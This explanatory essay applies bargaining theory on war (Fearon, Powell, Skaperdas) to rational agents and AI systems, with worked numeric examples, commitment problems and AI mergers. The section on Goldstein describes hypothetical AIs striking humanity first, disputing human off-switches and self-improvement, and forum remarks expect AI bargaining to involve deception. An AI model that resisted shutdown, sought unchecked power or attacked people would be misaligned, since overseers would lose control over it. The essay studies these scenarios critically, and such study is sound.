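# Can a fixed competitive environment stop rational agents from cooperating before time or energy runs out?

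## The question, and an example to test it on

A bargaining failure happens when agents fight over something even though there was an agreement they would all have preferred. An agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to further them, such as a state, a firm, a person or a computer program. It is rational if it chooses the actions it expects to serve those goals best. Fighting nearly always destroys something (lives, money, energy, part of the prize), so agents who could foresee the likely result of a fight would do better to divide the prize in that proportion and keep what the fight would have destroyed. Political scientists and economists have spent decades studying why this so often fails to happen. Some failures happen because agents misjudge things or lose their tempers, and the rest come from the rules they act under. The harder question is whether rules that the agents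 can't change could keep even perfectly rational agents from agreeing, at least until their time or energy runs out.

People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) have also argued over this question, for example in the comments under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a June 2017 post by the user cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post suggests that an AI deciding whether to cooperate with another AI faces much the same difficulty as an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself, since each has to rely on a mind that it cannot fully understand. One commenter concluded from this that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war. The commenter argued that an agent can send its source code as proof of its goals, but the code might be fake, and the more advanced the agents are, the harder it gets for either to prove anything.

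The reply was that "war wastes resources." On this view, agents fight only because they disagree about who would win, so at least one of them must be wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion, or even merge into a single successor. Another commenter cited Fearon (1995). *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives essentially two reasons why rationally led states might still fight. They may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to a bargain. The commenter was unsure whether superintelligence would bring the power to commit, and the problem of private information seemed even harder to dismiss.

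Neither side gave way, but the optimistic side did explain what it meant by "sufficiently rational", and much of the disagreement is about that definition. It held that sufficiently rational agents "should be able to precommit", meaning that they can bind their own later choices, and that an idea of rationality that leads to predictably worse results does not deserve the name. This definition assumes a large part of what the optimists need to show. It is also odd to make precommitment part of rationality, because whether an agent can bind itself depends partly on the means available to it. Someone else in the thread gave the example of markets, where enforced property rights serve as precommitment for buyers and sellers. Without courts, the traders would be just as intelligent but unable to make the same deals.

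So it seems more useful to assume the agents are as rational as anyone likes and ask what their environment allows. Their *environment* is the set of rules they act under: the actions open to them, the payoffs, whether anyone enforces agreements, and the time and energy available. A feature of the environment is *hard-coded* if it comes from outside and the agents cannot change it by agreement.

### Where the room for agreement comes from

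Fearon starts with what he calls the central puzzle of war, which is what stops the two sides from making a deal *ex ante*, before they fight. As long as both suffer some losses from fighting, war is inefficient *ex post*, meaning that in hindsight both would have been better off with the same final result and none of the losses. This holds even for a side that won and thinks the war was worth it.

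Several familiar explanations of war don't answer that question. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could police them. Fearon grants that nothing stops a state from using force under anarchy, but if force brings losses even to the winner, anarchy doesn't by itself explain why a state would choose force over a deal. Another explanation is that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses. That may well show that fighting is better than doing nothing, but not that it is better than every settlement on offer.

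An example with numbers makes the point easier to see. A and B contest 100 units of something that both want. If they fight, A takes everything with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and fighting costs each of them 10 units' worth, win or lose. Each cares only about its own expected number of units, so a certain 60 is exactly as good to it as a 60 percent chance of 100 (economists call such an agent risk-neutral). Fighting is then worth

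- to A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- to B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

These are the *disagreement payoffs*, what each agent gets if they reach no agreement, and they add up to 80. If the agents agree on a division and skip the fight, they share the full 100. The extra 20 is the *surplus*. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, so both prefer a division to fighting when A gets between 50 and 70. These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. A split of 60 to 40, for instance, leaves each agent 10 better off than fighting would. If A and B cannot reach such a division, or cannot keep to one, within the time and energy they have, the agreement is *foreclosed*.

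The general formula takes two lines. Let the whole prize count as 1, let x be A's share, let p be the probability that A wins, and write cA and cB for the two sides' costs. A prefers the deal when x is greater than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x and prefers the deal when that is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. So the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, which in the example is from 0.6 − 0.1 to 0.6 + 0.1. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight, and p has dropped out. (If one end falls outside the prize, below 0 or above 1, the range is cut off there, but it doesn't vanish.)

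Who is stronger determines where the range lies but does not affect whether one exists.

| Situation | Fighting is worth to A | Fighting is worth to B | Surplus | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 to 70 |
| A wins with probability 0.8 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70 to 90 |
| Fighting costs each side only 2 | 58 | 38 | 4 | 58 to 62 |
| Fighting costs nothing | 60 | 40 | 0 | none |

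The economists Baliga and Sjostrom draw the same lesson. They say that the balance of power, the distribution of resources and contested territory can't explain a war by themselves, and that an explanation must also cover why the parties didn't settle. *The puzzle of war* has a version of the example with the same odds, a prize of 10 million gold pieces and a cost of 2 million to each side. Relative to the prize, fighting costs each side twice as much as it costs A and B, and the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is twice as wide, giving the stronger side between 4 million and 8 million.

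This result does not require the agents to be risk-neutral. One possible division matches the odds, giving 60 to A and 40 to B. An agent that is neutral or averse to risk values a certain 60 at least as highly as a 60 percent chance of 100, and accepting it also avoids the losses from fighting. The same is true of B and its 40. So this division is always within the range for such agents, whatever their other preferences about risk. If both are averse to risk, a range exists even when fighting causes no losses, because the deal spares them the gamble.

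Fearon's result depends on three assumptions, and it might not hold in a real case where any of them fails. The first is that A has one true probability of winning and that both agents know this, even if their estimates of it differ. Overconfidence can keep them from seeing the bargaining range. If A and B each believe they would win with probability 0.7, each will hold out for more than 60, but there are only 100 units to divide. In this example, the room for a deal disappears once the two estimates add up to 1.2 or more. Fearon answers that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement has to come from private information, which is a problem about how bargaining proceeds.

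Fearon also assumes that no agent loves risk. An agent that prefers an even chance at everything to half for certain might reject every division of the 100 units. Fearon likens such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many. The assumption is reasonable for heads of state, who usually want to keep what they have, but weaker for a program, whose preferences depend on its design or training. Even risk-loving agents could agree to draw lots for the whole prize at odds of 60 to 40, which would give them the gamble without the losses of a fight.

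The remaining assumption is that A and B can divide the prize as finely as they like. Suppose instead that it is a single object, worth 100 to whoever holds it. If A gets it, B has 0 instead of the 30 it could expect from fighting; if B gets it, A has 0 instead of 50. Neither peaceful outcome satisfies both. Fearon thinks this problem is rarer than it looks, because there are usually ways to share or compensate for something that can't be divided. A could take the object and pay B between 30 and 50, just as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did with construction contracts. But custom can rule out such arrangements. When France and Prussia disagreed over which prince should take the Spanish throne, Fearon remarks, doubtless nobody thought of proposing that the two candidates alternate.

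A fixed environment can block cooperation when the prize can't be divided. If the available actions don't include payments, taking turns or drawing lots, A and B have no option that both prefer to fighting, even though fighting destroys 20. A commenter in the LessWrong thread raised a harsher case, in which the disputed resource is "the head of one of the rational agents on a plate". Payment would be worth little to the agent that had to die for it. Drawing lots would still spare both sides the damage of a fight, but the loser would then have every reason to fight anyway, so lots work only if something enforces the result.

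An obstacle to agreement also does not guarantee war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Finding an obstacle may be enough to show that an environment *can* stop an agreement, but to show that it *will*, one must also show that the obstacle holds whatever the agents try.

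### Three ways to hard-code competition

"A fixed competitive environment" could mean that the agents' payoffs are strictly opposed, that nobody enforces agreements, or that time or energy is finite. These conditions have very different consequences, but people conflate them.

A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player prefers the reverse. The standard case is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. A strictly competitive game has no outcome that both players prefer to another, so the surplus is zero. The last line of the table is an example. With risk-neutral agents and a free fight, the range shrinks to a single point, 60, where each side gets exactly what it would expect from fighting.

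This can happen even when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose each side still loses 10 units in a fight, as in the original example, but each agent now wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible. In a fight A expects 50 and B expects 30, so A expects to lead by 20. A peaceful division in which A gets x puts A ahead by x − (100 − x), or 2x − 100. A prefers the deal when x is above 60, and B, who wants A's lead to be small, prefers it when x is below 60. No share makes both prefer a deal, although the fight still destroys 20 units. Scoring agents by rank or by margin, as many contests do, is enough to remove the surplus from cooperating, even if nothing physical changes.

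This environment has stopped A and B from cooperating only in the sense that they will not cooperate. It has not ruled out any agreement, because there was nothing for them to agree on. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) makes the same distinction. It is about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), hypothetical AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, and it defines costly conflict as conflict where there is some other outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. It treats separately conflict that is costly by human standards but not by those of the AGIs. The contest over margins fits that second description quite well, because whoever owns the 100 units has lost 20 of them and neither agent minds.

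The strict case is also fragile. If A and B care mostly about the margin but give their own holdings a tenth as much weight, a narrow bargaining range opens again, from about 59.5 to about 60.5. Similarly, chess is strictly competitive in its scoring, but two tired players who both want to go home can gain by agreeing to a draw. So a claim that payoffs are strictly opposed has to cover everything the agents care about, including the effort of the contest itself. The claim also has to be limited to two agents, because with three, any two may gain jointly at the expense of the third even if the total never changes.

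A lack of enforcement doesn't reduce the surplus. A and B would still each gain 10 from the 60–40 split, but A might not leave B's 40 units alone once it holds its own 60. Fearon's complaint about anarchy applies here. The absence of courts, police and contract law only begins to explain why the bargain would fail. A full explanation has to show how that absence makes this particular bargain impossible to keep, which is not always the case.

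A finite clock or a finite *energy budget* (the stock that acting, talking and computing all draw on) also leaves a surplus at the outset, but bargaining may use it up. Suppose that every exchange of offers between A and B uses 2 of the 100 units. If they settle after ten exchanges, they have 80 left to share, no more than they would have had between them by fighting straight away. A tight budget can also make agreement easier. Fighting takes resources, and an agent that no longer has enough to fight has a worse alternative to agreement than it had before, so it should be easier to satisfy. Scarcity alone is therefore not enough to predict whether agents will cooperate.

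Real environments mix these features. A tournament between two programs might score by margin, offer no way to sign a contract and stop after 200 rounds. The payoffs are still the first thing to check. If they are strictly opposed, neither enforceable contracts nor more rounds will produce an agreement, because no agreement would benefit both programs.

### More time for what?

The optimists in the LessWrong thread were not much worried about time running out. One of them wrote that two AIs with the right decision theory "will instantly merge", even if one is friendly to humans and the other wants only paperclips. But the optimists also conceded later in the thread that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which almost nothing is known, and that it would probably involve all sorts of deception. Even with a proof that some deals would benefit both sides, the AIs would still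 need a method for choosing one, and any method takes time, so the merger would not be instant.

"More time" can mean at least three things, and they help with different problems. So the natural explanation for why agents fail to agree, that they needed more time, is ambiguous.

More time can mean more rounds of play. If A and B will contest a fresh 100 units every day, A has to weigh what it could grab today against what B might do tomorrow. The number of rounds left is the *horizon*, which the agents may or may not know. A longer horizon can give an agent a reason to keep an agreement that no court would enforce.

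It can also mean longer talks, where there is still one prize and one decision but the agents can exchange more offers before the fight starts. This may help them find a division or learn something about each other, but it doesn't stop A from attacking the day after they sign. Longer talks aren't always welcome either, because, as a commenter in the thread pointed out, the weaker side might drag out the negotiation if it gained power in the meantime.

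Or it can mean more computation, that is, more steps of reasoning before an agent has to choose. An agent might use them to predict the fight, check the other's source code, or work out what a complicated proposal would commit it to. A fast program could do a lot of this between two offers, so a time limit that looks short to a human observer may still allow plenty of reasoning, though a long one can allow very little when energy is scarce.

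One proposal from the thread shows how the three differ. Two AIs that cannot agree on who would win a war could simulate it, or fight a real one over 1 percent of the universe, and bind themselves in advance to accept the result. The simulation takes computation. Settling its terms takes talk, perhaps a lot of it, since the terms may favour one side. The loser also needs a reason to honour the result, which might be a binding commitment or the prospect of many more rounds. The plan can fail if the environment provides too little of any one of these, even if it provides plenty of the other two.

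Clifton and colleagues argue, informally, that agents who maximise expected value end up in wasteful conflict only under a short list of conditions, leaving aside edge cases they consider implausible. The full list, in an appendix published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, builds on Fearon's. If something like that is right, a person judging a particular case doesn't have to imagine every way talks might collapse. Once there is a surplus, they can check the obstacles one at a time: promises, merger, a known end to play, delay in bargaining, the time and energy spent thinking and talking, and hasty commitments. Promises come first because most of the other remedies also depend on agents who could still back out.

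## Check whether a promise would be kept

Suppose A and B agree on 60 units for A and 40 for B. Nobody enforces the deal, so each agent will keep it only while doing so is worth more than breaking it. Here, both agents do better by keeping it. If A attacked to get the other 40 units, it would risk the whole stock in a fight worth 50 to A, which is less than the 60 it already has. If B attacked, it would give up a safe 40 for a gamble worth 30. An unenforced deal inside the bargaining range can therefore hold, provided the odds and costs of fighting stay as they were when the agents made it.

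Agents often don't keep their promises. Fearon calls it a *commitment problem* when two sides can't reach a bargain that both would prefer to war, because at least one would have a reason to break it. This can happen when one side is growing stronger, when whoever attacks first has an advantage, or when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that all three cases share the same mechanism, a large and rapid change in what each side could get by fighting.

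### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will fall to 0.3 tomorrow, and both agents know this. They can fight today or wait, but neither can hand anything over until tomorrow. A fight tomorrow would be worth 20 to A (0.3 × 100 − 10) and 60 to B (0.7 × 100 − 10). B would then accept no less than 60, so the most A can get by waiting is 40. Fighting today is worth 50 to A (0.6 × 100 − 10), so A attacks, although the fight destroys 20 units that the two could have shared.

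B would promise A 55 units to prevent an attack, since B would then keep 45 instead of the 30 it expects if A attacks. But once B is strong, it can get 60 by fighting, so it will have no reason to hand over more than 40. A can work this out now, so the promise is worthless even though neither agent has misjudged or hidden anything.

Fearon thinks the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because it fears a rising one, doesn't consider whether a promise would be kept. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it has a reason to offer concessions to prevent one. But the concessions would have to continue after it had grown strong and lost that reason.

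Powell turns this into a general condition. In his model, the agents, A and B, have a new prize to divide in every period. Either can use force to lock in a share of everything still to come, but doing so destroys some of it. Suppose B is growing stronger. Let V be today's value of all the prizes, present and future. Let MA and MB be what A and B could lock in by fighting now, and MB′ what B could lock in by fighting next period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit received next period is worth today.

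B can give A the whole of this period's prize at most. From next period on, B will never accept less than MB′, so A can count only on what is left after that. Together these come to V − δMB′ in today's terms, and A fights if MA is greater. Rearranging gives the condition for a fight:

δMB′ − MB > V − (MA + MB)

The left side is how much B's fighting value grows in one period, and the right side is the surplus. In the example, leaving out discounting, B's fighting value grows by 30 (from 30 to 60) and the surplus is only 20, so A fights. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, B's fighting value would grow by 15. A could then get as much as 55 by waiting, so a deal would be possible. The cut-off for A's chance of winning is 0.4.

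A more destructive fight makes peace easier to keep, because it enlarges the surplus. If each side lost 20 units by fighting, A's attack today would be worth only 40, while waiting could bring A up to 50. Peace would then be possible despite the fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Paying in advance and paying in stages

The example assumed that B couldn't hand over anything today. Suppose instead that B can immediately give A other goods worth 30 units. A will get 20 to 40 in tomorrow's bargaining, so it ends up with 50 to 70 in total and B with 30 to 50. Neither does worse than it would by fighting today, and usually both do better. B could also give A part of the contested stock, but this works only if A can use it up or put it beyond B's reach by tomorrow.

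This repair could also fail, because A could take the 30 and attack anyway while it is still stronger. Powell's model rules that out, since an agent that accepts an offer can't fight until the next period. In a real case, the payment would have to arrive just as A's advantage ran out, or A would have to give up the means of attack in exchange.

The most B can give A in advance is whatever there is to hand over before the odds change. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide every day for 30 days. A fight settles who gets everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units for every day remaining. If A's chance of winning falls overnight from 0.6 to 0.3, A can get at most 100 units on the first day and 40 on each of the other 29 without fighting, or 1,260 in total. Fighting at once is worth 50 × 30, or 1,500. To match that, B would have to hand over 340 units on the first day, when only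 100 exist.

B could try to borrow the other 240 against its future income. This would work if a lender could make B repay once B was strong, but then promises would be enforceable after all.

A slower decline also helps. If A's chance falls by 0.05 a day for six days, B can leave A everything for those six days and 40 a day afterwards. A then gets 1,560 by waiting, which beats the 1,500 from fighting, and on each later day it still does better by continuing to wait. (Merely postponing a sudden drop wouldn't help, because A would face the original choice on its last strong day.)

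| How A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | Days in all | Most A can get by waiting | Worth of fighting at once | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 5 | 260 | 250 | wait |
| Overnight | 30 | 1,260 | 1,500 | fight |
| By 0.05 a day | 30 | 1,560 | 1,500 | wait |
| By 0.05 a day | 300 | 12,360 | 15,000 | fight |

The number of days matters as much as the speed of the decline. One day's transfer is a large part of a five-day total but a tiny part of a 300-day total. So a longer horizon can make A fight over a shift it would otherwise tolerate.

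The last line of the table also shows that peace can fail even when Powell's condition isn't met, although meeting the condition is enough to rule peace out. B's fighting value grows by much less than the surplus on each of those days, yet A still fights, because the small shifts add up before B has handed over enough. In a particular case, one should therefore add up all the change in the odds that will come before much has changed hands.

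It is harder to say how often this explains real wars. Powell's case rests partly on long wars, which private information explains poorly because the two sides should eventually have learned what they needed to know about each other. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell also points to 1939 and 1940, when Britain grew more willing to fight Germany as it became surer of Hitler's aims. Both observations suggest that better information would not have prevented some wars, but they don't show that shifting power caused those wars. Powell also acknowledges that any claim about what Hitler would have done with full information is a judgment about something that never happened.

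### Striking first, and prizes that confer power

The odds can also depend on who attacks first, even if neither agent grows stronger. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to A (0.75 × 100 − 10) and 45 to B (0.55 × 100 − 10). These add up to 110, but there are only 100 units to divide. Every division therefore leaves at least one agent wanting to attack, even though a fight destroys 20 units no matter who starts it.

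Powell's condition applies here too. If A spends today talking, B can strike first tomorrow, which raises B's fighting value from 15 to 45. That shift of 30 is again more than the surplus of 20. If striking first adds only 0.05 to the original odds, any share for A between 55 and 65 is still safe. No share is safe once the advantage exceeds 0.1. An environment that gives warning of an attack, or lets a victim hit back at full strength, can therefore protect a deal without a court.

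The disputed thing may itself be a source of strength, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell reports that Fearon studied this case in a later paper, from 1996, and found that the two sides never fight if the odds of winning change smoothly with the amount of territory each holds. This is surprising because each concession makes a state weaker and invites another demand, so one would expect it to refuse even the smallest. But the stronger side asks for only a little more each time, which leaves the weaker side just indifferent between giving in and fighting, so the weaker side steadily loses ground without going to war.

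The process can break down at a mountain pass or a river, where a small piece of land makes a big difference to the odds of winning. How large a jump in the odds it takes to cause a war depends on who makes the demands. If the dissatisfied side, the one gaining ground, makes them all, it takes the whole surplus and leaves the other side nothing to offset the jump, so even a small jump can cause a war when both sides care about the distant future. If the side losing ground makes the offers and fighting destroys a fifth of the value, war requires a jump of at least 0.25 in the chance of winning. It therefore matters whether the agents can divide what they are contesting into pieces each too small to change the odds much.

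Powell would also treat the indivisible prize from the previous section as a commitment problem, since both sides would prefer drawing lots to fighting if something held the loser to the result. He compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. This corrects Fearon, but it makes little difference when judging an environment where agents can't draw lots.

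A similar problem can arise inside an agent that is a group. A ruling faction may expect to stay in power if it wins a war and to lose power if it settles. Its rivals at home could compensate it for settling, since settling would leave more to share, but they can't be trusted to do so once they are in charge. The faction then chooses a war that makes the country as a whole poorer.

### When a longer future makes fighting more attractive

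The argument so far has assumed that keeping the peace uses no resources. In practice, each side may have to spend resources in every period on staying armed, so that an attack would be unprofitable. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that he worried the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate route to war, one that doesn't require a shift in the odds of winning. If the arms needed to protect the status quo use up more than a war would destroy, at least one side prefers to fight.

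Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that an agent that beats its rival today may be in a stronger position tomorrow, so the rewards of winning compound. If the two settle, both give up the chance of a permanent advantage, and that chance is worth more the further ahead they look. This contradicts the common assumption that more time always favours cooperation.

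The mechanism is easiest to see in a model from *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014). Two equal rivals have 100 units to divide in each round, and each must spend 30 on arms whether or not they fight. A fight destroys 30 units, in that round only. The loser drops out for good, and the winner takes all 100 units in every later round without needing arms. After each round there is a fixed chance, the *continuation probability*, that another will follow.

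Armed peace uses up 60 units in every round. A fight destroys 30 units once but saves those 60 in every later round, so fighting is worthwhile if the two expect to save more than 30 units on arms. If the continuation probability is p, the expected number of further rounds is p/(1 − p). Fighting is therefore worthwhile when 60 × p/(1 − p) > 30, which means p must be above one third.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair could split the prize or fight, which meant letting a computer draw a winner at even odds. They fought if either student chose to. The table gives each player's expected points and how often the students chose to fight. It also includes a disarmed peace, in which both players share the prize and spend nothing on arms, though the students did not have that option.

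| Chance of another round | Armed peace | Fighting | Disarmed peace | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 200 | 66% |

The students fought far more often when there was likely to be a future, although the difference between a 0.5 and a 0.75 chance was too small to draw a conclusion from. The experimenters had made fighting the better-paid choice whenever the chance of a future was above one third, so the result mainly shows that people respond to such payoffs. It doesn't show whether real conflicts have them. At 0.75, about a third of the choices were still for peace, even though fighting was worth nearly twice as much. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students may have disliked the risk.

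At 0.5 and 0.75, both players expect more from a fight than from armed peace. Both would prefer to disarm and share, which beats fighting by 45 points at every horizon, but they can't make a lasting agreement about arms, and an agent that disarmed alone would be at the other's mercy.

The result therefore requires that arms be a continuing expense no treaty can remove, and that victory weaken the rival for a long time. McBride and Skaperdas report similar results when an agent must lose a series of small conflicts before it drops out, so elimination in a single fight isn't essential. It does matter that a loser can't come back to retaliate, because the threat of retaliation makes a long future favourable to cooperation in other repeated games. Borrowing could have bought off A in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here, because war breaks out in this model even when one side can pay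 the other any amount.

The argument is weaker if the winner has other rivals. If it still has to spend 30 a round on arms after winning, the fight saves only the loser's 30, and the continuation probability has to be above one half for fighting to be worthwhile. A winner in a crowded environment might save even less.

*The Costs of Conflict* challenges a different assumption, that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. If more arms mean more destruction, which seems more reasonable, cooperation becomes more likely. The paper compares a model of this kind with one where destruction is fixed, and tests both in a laboratory experiment that builds on earlier work by McBride and Skaperdas. The objection seems right for most weapons, since the arms that use up resources in peacetime would also make war more destructive. It would apply less where one side could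 win quickly and leave most of the prize intact.

### The argument applied to humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between people and AGIs. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because a side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. In his account, humanity is the declining side. If AI systems keep improving, people can't count on them to keep today's bargain later, so people may want to fight while they still can, and an AI that foresees this may strike first.

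Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift. AI systems have improved predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AI may eventually speed up its own development. He considers the sudden gains among the most dangerous, citing Fearon's result about smooth changes. He also thinks two likely disputes, over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off switch for it, would themselves be about power. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power to a limited extent.

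That last step doesn't follow from the theory he uses. Rational agents can often bargain over limited shifts, provided each shift is small compared with the surplus and the agents can transfer enough to each other along the way. An agreement that let an AI improve in small steps that people could check might hold where one that allowed a single large step would not. The off-switch is harder, because a switch that either works or doesn't looks more like the mountain pass.

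Goldstein also doesn't estimate either side of Powell's inequality. A war between people and AIs might destroy a lot that both want, and the surplus from peace would then be large enough for peace to survive a big shift in power. Two parts of his case are in some tension. To argue that the sides would misjudge each other, he points out that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. But this also weakens his inference from a sudden jump in measured ability to a sudden jump in military power.

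His other commitment problem is how to keep a war limited once it has begun. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore wants to hold back only if it expects the other to. Human armies have relied on shared conventions, such as sparing civilians or not crossing a border, which work partly because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities for its opponent to spare in return. This seems a fair worry about how a war would escalate, but it explains less about why one would start.

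Goldstein's remedies include slowing the growth of AI capabilities, keeping AIs from improving other AIs, and giving AIs property and contract rights so that they gain more from trade. The shift in power isn't hard-coded as it was for A and B, since people build these systems and could build them more slowly. But these people aren't all on one side. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to rival states and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops an AI far more capable than humans. A state that agreed to slow down would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and a rival that broke the agreement might soon be too strong to punish.

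## Check whether the agents could merge instead

Without enforcement, rational agents keep a promise only if they still have reason to when the time comes. A *merger* avoids this problem because the agents hand their resources to a single successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals, then shut down, leaving nobody to break the deal. Two people would do something similar if they wrote a robot's instructions together, left it everything they owned and died.

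To merge, A and B first agree how much weight their successor will give to each agent's goals. They build it somewhere both can watch, and each checks that it will really pursue the agreed combination. Then both transfer what they own to it and switch off. The environment has to allow every one of these steps. Two programs in a tournament where the only moves are "share" and "attack" can't build a successor, so they can't merge.

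### The case for merging

Dai (2008), in a mailing list post titled *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates a permanent new one, because the people who run a company don't always serve its owners. Dai argued that AIs could avoid this problem too. Each would only need to check their joint successor once, while it was being built, which seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. Any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily until only one agent remained.

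This argument addresses the effort of checking but not the effort of agreeing on the weights. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai calls it likely that AIs will coordinate with less effort and on a larger scale than people can, and gives merger as an example. But Dai takes this ability as a premise and discusses what would follow from it, such as AIs needing no laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post ends by asking whether readers agree that AIs will have this ability.

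The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar deal, now known as a *values handshake*, in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*. He published it on April Fools' Day, which gives him plausible deniability, according to Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces the main passage. In Alexander's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war could wipe out either of them, leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, or drive the loser to destroy everything. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, they can instead rewrite themselves as one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI could put each resource to its best use without trading, and it would face outsiders as a single power.

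Alexander is describing superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people, and he makes the large assumptions that they trust each other and agree on the odds. Such agents would already have lost most of their reasons to fight, and an ordinary treaty might serve them almost as well as merging.

### Turning two goals into one

The usual proposal is for the successor to maximise a weighted sum. Write UA for A's *utility function*, which assigns a higher number to an outcome the more A likes it, and UB for B's. The successor picks whatever gives the highest expected value of

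w × UA + (1 − w) × UB

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goals.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this formula, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem for an agent that makes a series of decisions. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. If A and B have the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some fixed w.

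In the proof, each plan is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The successor can choose between two plans at random, so any point on the line between them is also available, and the points together form a shape without dents. At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line can touch this shape without cutting into it. All points on that line have the same weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights given by the line's slope, and no available plan has a higher sum.

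An example shows what the successor would do. Suppose the 100 contested units are 50 of wire and 50 of sheet metal. A unit of wire makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a unit of sheet metal makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. A cares only about the number of paperclips, and B only about thumbtacks. The odds are 60 to 40 as before, and in a fight each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the 150 items it could make from the whole stock.

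| Arrangement | Paperclips (A) | Thumbtacks (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting (expected) | 75 | 45 |
| Splitting each material 60–40, with no trade | 90 | 60 |
| Merger, w below 1/3 | 0 | 150 |
| Merger, w between 1/3 and 2/3 | 100 | 100 |
| Merger, w above 2/3 | 150 | 0 |

With w at 0.6, the successor turns all the wire into paperclips and all the sheet into thumbtacks, which is better for both agents than splitting the materials. They could get the same result by splitting the materials and then swapping sheet for wire, if each trusted the other to deliver. The successor makes 100 of each rather than a 60–40 mix, because the weight only sets how many thumbtacks it would give up for one more paperclip. The effect of a given weight also depends on the units of the utility functions, since doubling all the numbers in A's function has the same effect as doubling A's weight relative to B's.

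The difference between a weight and a share matters more in the original example, where all 100 units are alike and each agent wants as many as possible. If A gets x units, the weighted sum at w = 0.6 is 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), or 40 + 0.2x. This is highest when x is 100, so the successor would give everything to A. B would do better by fighting, which is worth 30 to it. At w = 0.5, every division gives the same total, so the successor has no reason to prefer any of them. No fixed weight by itself therefore produces the 60–40 split.

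In one proposal from discussions on LessWrong, the agents deal with this by bargaining over a lottery on weights. A and B would agree to a single draw, with a 0.6 chance that the successor serves only A's goal and a 0.4 chance that it serves only B's. A can then expect 60 units and B 40, and both prefer this to fighting. The proposal uses a lottery because, when the possible outcomes lie along a straight line, as they do when two agents divide a fixed sum, any single weight either picks an extreme or leaves a tie. The draw would have to happen after the handover, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with. A draw at that point would also work for a prize that the agents can't divide.

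The lottery isn't always necessary. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes the same difficulty in hitting a chosen point and suggests altering the utilities very slightly to turn the line into a curve. If the agents are risk-averse, the line is already curved. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of what it gets, a weight of about 0.55 on A produces exactly 60 and 40, and both agents would prefer that certain split to the lottery.

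Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine which weight the agents should choose. Critch points out that a successor that served only one party would still be Pareto-optimal. Merging doesn't help either when the goals are strictly opposed, as in the contest over margins. Such goals cancel out at equal weights, and at any other weights the successor works for one side.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

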